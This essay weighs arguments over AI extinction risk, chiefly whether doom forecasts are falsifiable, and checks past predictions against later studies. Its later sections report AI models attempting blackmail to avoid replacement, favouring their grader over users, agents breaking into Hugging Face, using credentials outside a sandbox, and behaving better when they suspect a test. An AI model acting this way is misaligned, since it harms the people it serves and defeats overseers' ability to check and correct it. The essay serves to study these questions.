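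In a debate about how abruptly AI will transform the economy, Yudkowsky once predicted that growth would probably stay at 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Until those last seconds, that world looks the same as one in which AI is harmless, so a sceptic would see no warning in the growth figures. But if AI pushes growth to 30% a year and people live through it, that will count against his forecast.

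### Testable against which rival?

*OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI publicly stake its reputation on some testable claim about controlling its own AI. A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that people who expect disaster could make surprising, falsifiable predictions themselves, without OpenAI, and that they had largely failed to do so.

Another commenter there answered that they had made plenty, and compared the dispute to one about a dog in a burning room. Some people warn that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and the dog will burn to death. The rising temperature proves them right against anyone who said the fire would go out, but not against someone who agrees that the fire will grow and expects the dog to survive.

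Similarly, the arrival of capable AI is strong evidence for "AI will be capable and dangerous" over "nobody alive today will see capable AI". But it doesn't distinguish "capable and dangerous" from "capable and harmless", because both predicted it and the likelihood ratio is 1. The commenter concluded that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival, which is then equally unfalsifiable. A sceptic who expects capable, harmless AI has made no more successful predictions than the people he is criticising.

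1a3orn answered that the successful predictions had little to do with the theory of doom. Another participant credited two earlier forecasters, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted in the 1990s that human-level AI would arrive within decades. Kurzweil is an optimist, so his success doesn't help distinguish between the two remaining theories. The fire comparison also assumes its conclusion, because it treats the effect of a superintelligence on people, which nobody has yet seen, as if it were as well known as the effect of fire on dogs.

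The claim that the optimist's and the pessimist's predictions are equally falsifiable is also wrong on Popper's definition. A catastrophe would refute "AI will never kill everyone", but no number of years without one would refute "AI will one day kill everyone", so the optimist's prediction is more falsifiable.

Defenders can reply that a theory that gives catastrophe a definite probability gradually loses support as years pass without one. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a theory that gives catastrophe a 1% chance each year, and the rival theory gives it none. Under the first theory, the chance of fifty years without a catastrophe is 61%, so after fifty such years their confidence should have dropped to 38%. This reply works only for people who have committed to a rate, because without one they never have to lower their confidence, however long they wait.

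The theory that advanced AI will be dangerous and the theory that it will be harmless might predict different behaviour in today's models, which would allow them to be tested before the outcome is known. Duncan Sabien, who endorses Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wrote that MIRI's predictions about deception, hacking and emergent drives in current systems "are being borne out". How strongly this supports the theory that AI will be dangerous depends on how likely the same behaviour would be if that theory were false.

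Suppose someone gives the risk theory a 20% chance, and thinks current models would have a 90% chance of misbehaving if it is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, models misbehave in 180 of the 200 where the theory is true and 400 of the 800 where it is false. Seeing misbehaviour should therefore raise the person's confidence in the theory to 180 out of 580, or about 31%. Seeing none should lower it to 20 out of 420, or about 5%.

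The good result would have changed their view more than the bad one, because the theory predicted misbehaviour so strongly. Defenders who cite the bad results therefore can't ignore the good ones. The 0.5, the probability of misbehaviour if the theory is false, matters as much as the 0.9, the probability if it is true. People who think, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu do, that such conduct is simply human might put both figures at 0.9, and would then learn nothing from seeing it.

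The same rule counts against the charge of unfalsifiability. Critics say that people at MIRI have become more pessimistic over the years. If events caused that change, different events could have made them less pessimistic, so their theory was testable all along. Some pessimists reply that they learned mostly from reading other researchers' safety plans and finding the flaws. Even that implies a modest forecast that the field will continue to lack a clear theory of how to make AI safe.

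### Several routes to one disaster

In an interview with The Hub recorded before the debate, Tegmark gave three routes to disaster in a single answer: rogue AI, terrorists, and machines outcompeting people. These are alternatives, and any one of them would be enough, so a speaker who moves from one to the next isn't necessarily abandoning the earlier ones because they ran into trouble.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three independent routes to an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the total risk is about 14%. If a critic refutes one route, the risk falls to about 10%. A defender who replies that the other two remain is right, but must also lower the total. Keeping it at 14% after one route is refuted, and again after a second, would justify the charge that the argument keeps changing.

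Someone can also keep the total estimate high by finding a new route each time an old one fails. That may be legitimate if the original estimate included an allowance for routes nobody had thought of, but then each new route should use up part of that allowance and leave the total roughly unchanged.

Tegmark's routes aren't independent either, since they all depend on AI becoming very powerful. Suppose the chance of that is 50%, and that each route then has a 10% chance. Each is still 5% likely overall, and the total is still about 14%. But evidence that AI will never become that powerful would now rule out all three, and evidence that it will would nearly double the total, to 27%. An argument about capability, such as LeCun's about language models, can therefore lower the total more than an argument against any single route.

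Critics prefer to count the steps that must all happen for an AI to escape, improve itself unobserved and kill everyone. If there are five steps with a 60% chance each, the chance of all five is only 8%. Soares has instead described his case as one where many separate routes lead to disaster. Both methods are correct arithmetic, but people can easily abuse them by dividing a disaster into more steps to make it look unlikely, or into more routes to make it look likely, without adjusting the probabilities.

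Sceptics also have several separate reasons to expect that disaster will be avoided. LeCun expects guardrails to work, other people's AI to police any that goes rogue, and companies to shelve whatever they can't make safe. If each of these had an independent 50% chance of preventing a given disaster, all three would fail only one time in eight. A defender who refutes one of them still has to answer the other two, just as LeCun would still have to answer Tegmark's other arguments after ruling out rogue AI. Here too the safeguards may fail together, for example if a system is good at hiding its faults from everyone.

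### Who has to prove what

Tegmark and Bengio think developers should have to prove their systems are safe. Tegmark told The Hub that biotech companies in the 1950s also asked to regulate themselves, until their medicines had killed so many people that politicians created the Food and Drug Administration. His dates are wrong. Since 1938, American companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, because a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in 1937.

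The actual history still supports Tegmark on who should bear the burden of proof, though Congress acted after people had died, not on a theory about future deaths. A drug company also knows how to meet the requirement, by running trials. There is no agreed trial for superintelligence, so the same rule would amount to a ban until someone designs one. Defenders who want a ban should argue for it openly.

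Bengio's argument starts from uncertainty. He told The Hub that researchers might find what current systems lack within a few years, or might need decades, and asked, "can we take a chance?" In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he multiplies several probabilities to get the overall risk. Since nobody knows their true values, he proposes averaging the result over a range of values, perhaps from a poll of experts.

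An average like this gives a lot of weight to the most worried experts. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 20%, the average is about 2%, roughly twenty times the typical expert's estimate. Bengio could say that this is appropriate, because even a one-in-ten chance that the worried expert is right is a good reason to be careful. A critic could answer that whoever picks the experts can determine the result by deciding whom to include.

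Taken to an extreme, the argument would justify almost anything. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals 8,000 expected deaths, and for many far-fetched disasters, someone would put the odds that high. The usual comparison is with Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile, because the reward is infinite. 1a3orn gave the example of a prophet who announces God's wrath. People would want to see some miracles before punishing themselves, and if they didn't require such evidence, they would fall for one cult after another.

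So precaution needs some threshold of plausibility. Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, rejects the comparison with Pascal, and he is right that the case for AI risk is better than the prophet's, because AI systems exist and are visibly improving. Steven Byrnes made a similar point by imagining that astronomers could see a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer each year. No one would have a tested model for estimating how likely the aliens were to wipe people out, but "negligible" would obviously be the wrong answer.

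Another commenter under the LessWrong post suggested asteroids as a model. After scientists realised that one had probably killed the dinosaurs, governments paid astronomers to search the sky rather than moving everyone underground, and the search showed that the danger was small. This suggests that it should take little evidence to justify studying a risk and much more to justify halting an industry. Many sceptics could accept the case for study, but unfortunately much of the argument has been about halting the industry.

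The higher threshold depends on what would be given up as well as on probabilities. Mitchell warned in The Hub that talk of extinction could deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits. Barnett put the chance of extinction below 20%, which could still be far more risk than people accept from other technologies, yet he opposed stopping AI research. He expected AI to save and improve a great many lives, and thought a pause would mostly delay it without making it much safer. Someone with the same estimate who expected a pause to produce working safety methods could reasonably support one.

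### Four questions in one debate

Byrnes, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought all four speakers in the Munk debate kept switching between questions. They were supposed to be debating whether the risk exists, but they also argued about when dangerous AI might arrive, what governments should do about it, and whether it deserves more attention than other problems, often without saying they had changed questions.

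On timing, Byrnes wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would refuse to call it an existential threat because the date was so far off. He complained that Bengio had come close to conceding that the worry depends on AI arriving within twenty years. Bengio had told The Hub before the debate that he would be worried even if AI took twenty years to arrive, since governments have done very little about climate change in decades.

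Byrnes pointed out that someone can think alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting Prohibition back. He guessed that AI had a more than 50% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years, yet he mildly opposed a proposed ban on training very large models. Barnett, whose estimate was much lower, also opposed a halt, so a listener could infer almost nothing from their policy views about how large they think the risk is.

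Mitchell said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Byrnes replied that by this logic every problem distracts from every other. His reply is too simple, because money and public attention are limited, and he has accepted elsewhere that people have to choose. But how much attention extinction deserves depends heavily on how likely it is, which Mitchell's argument about priorities did not address.

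Sliding like this can easily look like moving the goalposts. Suppose a speaker says that AI could kill everyone, and an opponent answers that it won't be capable of that for thirty years. The speaker replies that thirty years is soon enough that we should start preparing now. The audience may hear a retreat from "AI will kill us" to "we should do some research", although the speaker's first claim hasn't changed and the opponent hasn't denied it. LeCun can seem equally evasive when he says that there is no threat because engineers will deal with it. Byrnes compared this with city fires, which rarely spread because fire departments stop them. One person will say that fire is therefore not a threat to cities, and another that it is a threat that fire departments keep under control.

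Byrnes's explanation fits live debates, where people have seconds to answer and haven't agreed on the question. It is much less useful for defending someone who published one theory of the danger in 2008 and a different one fifteen years later.

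## What each side predicted and what has happened since

Critics of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI often say that MIRI used to warn that AI would misunderstand what people want. When ChatGPT turned out to understand people rather well, these critics say, MIRI began warning that AI will understand people and not care. This is the best-documented dispute over whether the argument changed, and the old texts are still online.

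### Understanding and caring

These critics usually have in mind *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which describes an imaginary machine, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until the user's wish comes true. A man wishes for his mother to be far away from a burning building, and the machine throws her out of it. He also has a button to press if he regrets a wish, and the machine avoids any future in which he presses it. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. Soares told a similar story in a 2017 talk, about the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* that keeps fetching water until it floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

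Language models rarely make this kind of mistake. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) collects MIRI's old texts and argues that its researchers should become more optimistic. Barnett later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but in this earlier piece he rejected the simple version of the accusation, agreeing that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values.

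Barnett's complaint was about a narrower problem, which MIRI called value identification or value specification. Solving it requires a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still be no use for this, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gives sensible ratings to anyone who asks. Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify what people value and to get an AI to care about it, and that the first had turned out to be easier than expected.

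In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. Barnett answered that he hadn't accused Yudkowsky of thinking that. Another participant, Gallabytes, said the disagreement was about what would happen before superintelligence, not about superintelligence itself.

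Dated texts contradict the simple form of the charge against MIRI, that it changed its argument. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who worked there, published the post "The genie knows, but doesn't care" in response to Richard Loosemore. Loosemore had argued that a machine confused enough to mistake a drug drip for human happiness would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger replied that a superintelligence would know exactly what people meant, but that knowing it would not make the machine adopt it as a goal. Mitchell made essentially the same argument as Loosemore in 2019.

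Barnett quotes a passage about the complexity of human preferences from Soares's paper on value learning. In that paper's abstract, Soares warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI's 2017 technical agenda used contraception to illustrate the same point. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Both texts came out before GPT-2.

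But Bensinger's post also made an argument that has held up badly. It said programmers could not simply tell an AI to do what they mean, because the first version would be too crude to understand the instruction, and by the time it did understand, it would be too powerful to correct. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky may have meant only that the two abilities would arrive close together, which a defender in the thread thought could still happen. Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI as good with language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 to arrive so early.

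This mistake matters in practice because models understood English long before they could do anything very dangerous. Engineers can therefore ask one model to judge another's plans, or make a model reason in plain words that people can read. Gallabytes gave the second as an example. Bensinger answered that such methods might help a little but don't solve a major part of the problem. That may be true, but an unexpected tool should still make people at least slightly more hopeful.

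Another reply accepted this point. Its author counted language models as slightly good news, but saw the success of deep learning as "a huge update against alignment success", because nobody can see how these networks reach their answers. MIRI had worked for years on making AI easier to analyse, so the worry about opacity was not made up to answer this criticism. Still, people who offset good news with bad should say how much weight they give each, because otherwise no amount of good news would have to make them less pessimistic.

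"It understands but does not care" passes Lakatos's test only if it predicts something. Bensinger argued that caring is harder to train because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, causing it to make mistakes, while an AI with the wrong goals can do astrophysics just as well. The commenter 1a3orn objected that developers decide what training rewards, so they can punish bad conduct as reliably as false statements. Bensinger replied that an AI might want something unrelated and work out that pleasing its programmers is the best way to get it. That AI would score as well as one that shared their goals, so training could not tell the two apart. This implies that training may produce models that want good marks more than they want to help, and researchers can look for such models.

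Barnett also asked for something that people can do but models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on texts written before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He did not expect it to come up with the indirect schemes safety researchers have since devised, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. This is a real prediction, but it would be expensive to test, and Soares himself thought it only loosely connected to the point in dispute.

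### The sceptics' forecasts

LeCun made the most precise forecast of the four Munk debaters. In June 2023 he bet that within five years autoregressive language models would disappear and more controllable systems able to reason and plan would replace them. The bet runs until June 2028. As of December 2026, the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still language models. LeCun was right that people would want machines that reason and plan, but companies built them by training language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which he did not allow for in his bet.

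LeCun's prediction could still prove right, but nobody has settled what would count as right. If the best system of 2028 contains a language model as one part among several, LeCun could say that the old kind of system is gone, while his critics could say that it is still in use.

LeCun's opinion of language models has changed little. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he still considered them a dead end and had left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. At a conference in Seoul that October, he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or foresee the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). His new forecast, which has no date, is that the next breakthrough will come from systems that can understand,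 predict and act in the physical world (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). He had also told people in an interview not to listen to AI executives, who have "a vested interest" in the products they sell (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*). The same caution now applies to him as the founder of AMI Labs.

LeCun also said in Seoul that today's AI only replays knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). These remarks fit awkwardly with what he said in 2023. Mathematics and software development are large exceptions for a technology he calls a dead end. He could make the rest of the claim testable by naming a task he expects language models to still fail in 2028.

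He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In 2023 he had called these models "intrinsically unsafe" and proposed replacing them, telling The Hub, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." The two positions are compatible if he was thinking of human-level models then and of today's chatbots now. But he is still not worried, and his reason has changed from replacing the models to adjusting them. Critics would probably call it a moving target if Yudkowsky had changed his argument in this way.

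In a 2023 interview, Griffiths asked LeCun what he would need to see to become concerned. LeCun talked about why Hinton had changed his mind and why he disagreed with Hinton, but he never named an observation that would worry him. He also said that engineers would develop advanced systems in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

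He may be right about the cause. The incident also fits his expectation that failures will be visible and that people will survive to fix them. But he had reassured Griffiths that competent engineers would keep such systems contained, so incompetent engineering counts against his forecast. If the agents really did what they were asked and caused a break-in that nobody wanted, they resembled Soares's broom in that respect.

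LeCun told The Hub in 2023 that people won't build advanced AI if they can't make it safe. This is his most comforting claim, but it is nearly impossible to test, because after any accident he can say that people could have built the system safely and did it badly. He could make it testable by naming a failure serious enough to make a company stop. If that failure happened, everyone could see whether the company stopped.

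Mitchell's forecasts have held up better, partly because they were cautious. She told The Hub that AI systems had "no agency of their own", and that she saw no evidence they would become autonomous enough "in any near future" to replace every aspect of what people do. When she spoke, GPT-4 needed a person to type in every step of the CAPTCHA test. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents, working unaided, had completed 46% of the research tasks assigned to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

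The picture of AI as a tool that people operate step by step is therefore out of date. Mitchell's forecast still holds, since agents that fail more than half of such tasks have not replaced every aspect of anyone's work. Entry-level jobs have not disappeared either. In the American figures that Angelo cites, 77% of the class of 2025 found a job within three months of graduating, up from 63% the year before. But a forecast that AI will not replace every aspect of someone's work is very hard to get wrong, and "near future" could mean two years or twenty. Her remark about agency combines a claim about behaviour, which people can check, with a claim that machines have no desires, which nobody knows how to test.

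### The worried side's forecasts

Tegmark told Griffiths in June 2023 that "many people" expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one. It had not arrived by June 2025, so those people were wrong. The forecast was not strictly Tegmark's own, but he used it to argue that waiting was too dangerous.

Bengio's forecast was vaguer and less likely to be proved wrong. He told Griffiths that he did not know when AI would surpass people. Elsewhere in 2023 he gave a range of five to twenty years, or 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to judge. He also thought that AI lacked slow, deliberate thinking and that researchers might find a way to add it within a few years. That prediction has held up better, since OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024.

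The more informative forecasts are about how AI will behave. In his argument about self-preservation, Bengio added that a system might need "to please us, to fool us". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had also predicted self-preservation in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Neither said how often such behavior would occur or in what year.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models by giving them control of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model reads that the executive about to replace it with another system is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models almost never attempted blackmail.

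Omohundro and Bengio had predicted the direction of this result years in advance. The 96% blackmail rate comes from a scenario that the researchers designed to leave the model few other ways to save itself, so it does not estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Anyone who thinks such conduct is simply human will also say that they expected the result.

The early prediction that most closely matches a later experiment is about reward-seeking. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that training on human ratings would teach capable models to pursue high ratings, even when this conflicts with what their developers want. Ordinary tests can't easily detect this, because the answer that helps the user usually also pleases the grader.

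Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The run included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more.

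The experiment would have counted against Cotra, and against Bensinger's claim that training does not reliably produce caring, if later versions had sided more with users. But it was one run of one model, without the safety training that a company would add before release. Barnett and his co-authors could also point out that a model that learns to please its grader has learned exactly what its training rewarded, which is roughly what they say happens. This would defend their theory of how training works, but it would also make the theory less reassuring.

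Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since made the kind of prediction critics ask for, one that other laboratories can now test. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues calculated that more varied training with the same computing power should favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

Some recent results favour the sceptics. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). LeCun and Barnett both expect companies to notice faults and reduce them from one version to the next, and the drop looks like an example.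 But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

### When the model suspects a test

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported testing a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. If models behave better when they think someone is checking, their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks.

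If a laboratory runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, provided every test counts. If the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of them, and only the other 40 count, the rate could be as high as 7%. These figures are a rough guide, since a model may consider that it is being tested and dismiss the idea, or suspect a test without mentioning it.

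A sceptic will say that defenders of AI-risk arguments take bad behaviour in a test as evidence that AI is dangerous, and good behaviour as evidence that it knew about the test. If defenders dismiss every good result for this reason, no test can count against their argument.

The idea that a dangerous AI could behave well in tests predates the good results, so it is not an ad hoc revision. In a 2013 comment under Bensinger's post, Yudkowsky warned that flawed designs might work well while an AI was weaker than people, and that the AI would have a motive to hide its real goals as it approached human level. But a theory that predicts good behaviour in tests gets no support when a model behaves well, and it needs some other observation that could refute it.

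The blackmail study provides evidence that good test results should be discounted somewhat. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that it was, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The model sorted the runs itself, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but it shows how to measure the discount instead of assuming it. If models behaved equally well whether or not they suspected a test, defenders of the risk arguments would have to count good results almost in full. Bad results should be checked the same way, since a model that thinks it is in a story may play the villain. That doesn't explain the blackmail here, because Claude behaved worse when it took the situation to be real.

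A model's suspicion that it is being tested is not by itself a sign of bad intentions. Many tests look artificial, and an honest model that was good at detecting this would also point it out.

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In an October 2026 review of that part of the report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said its best guess was that the claim was correct. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

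If those methods would have produced a reassuring result either way, that result is poor evidence. METR bases its own judgement on the models' capabilities, which evaluators can measure more directly, although a model could deliberately underperform. LeCun gave the same reason in Seoul when he said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Both could be right about 2026, but their shared reason weakens as models become more capable.
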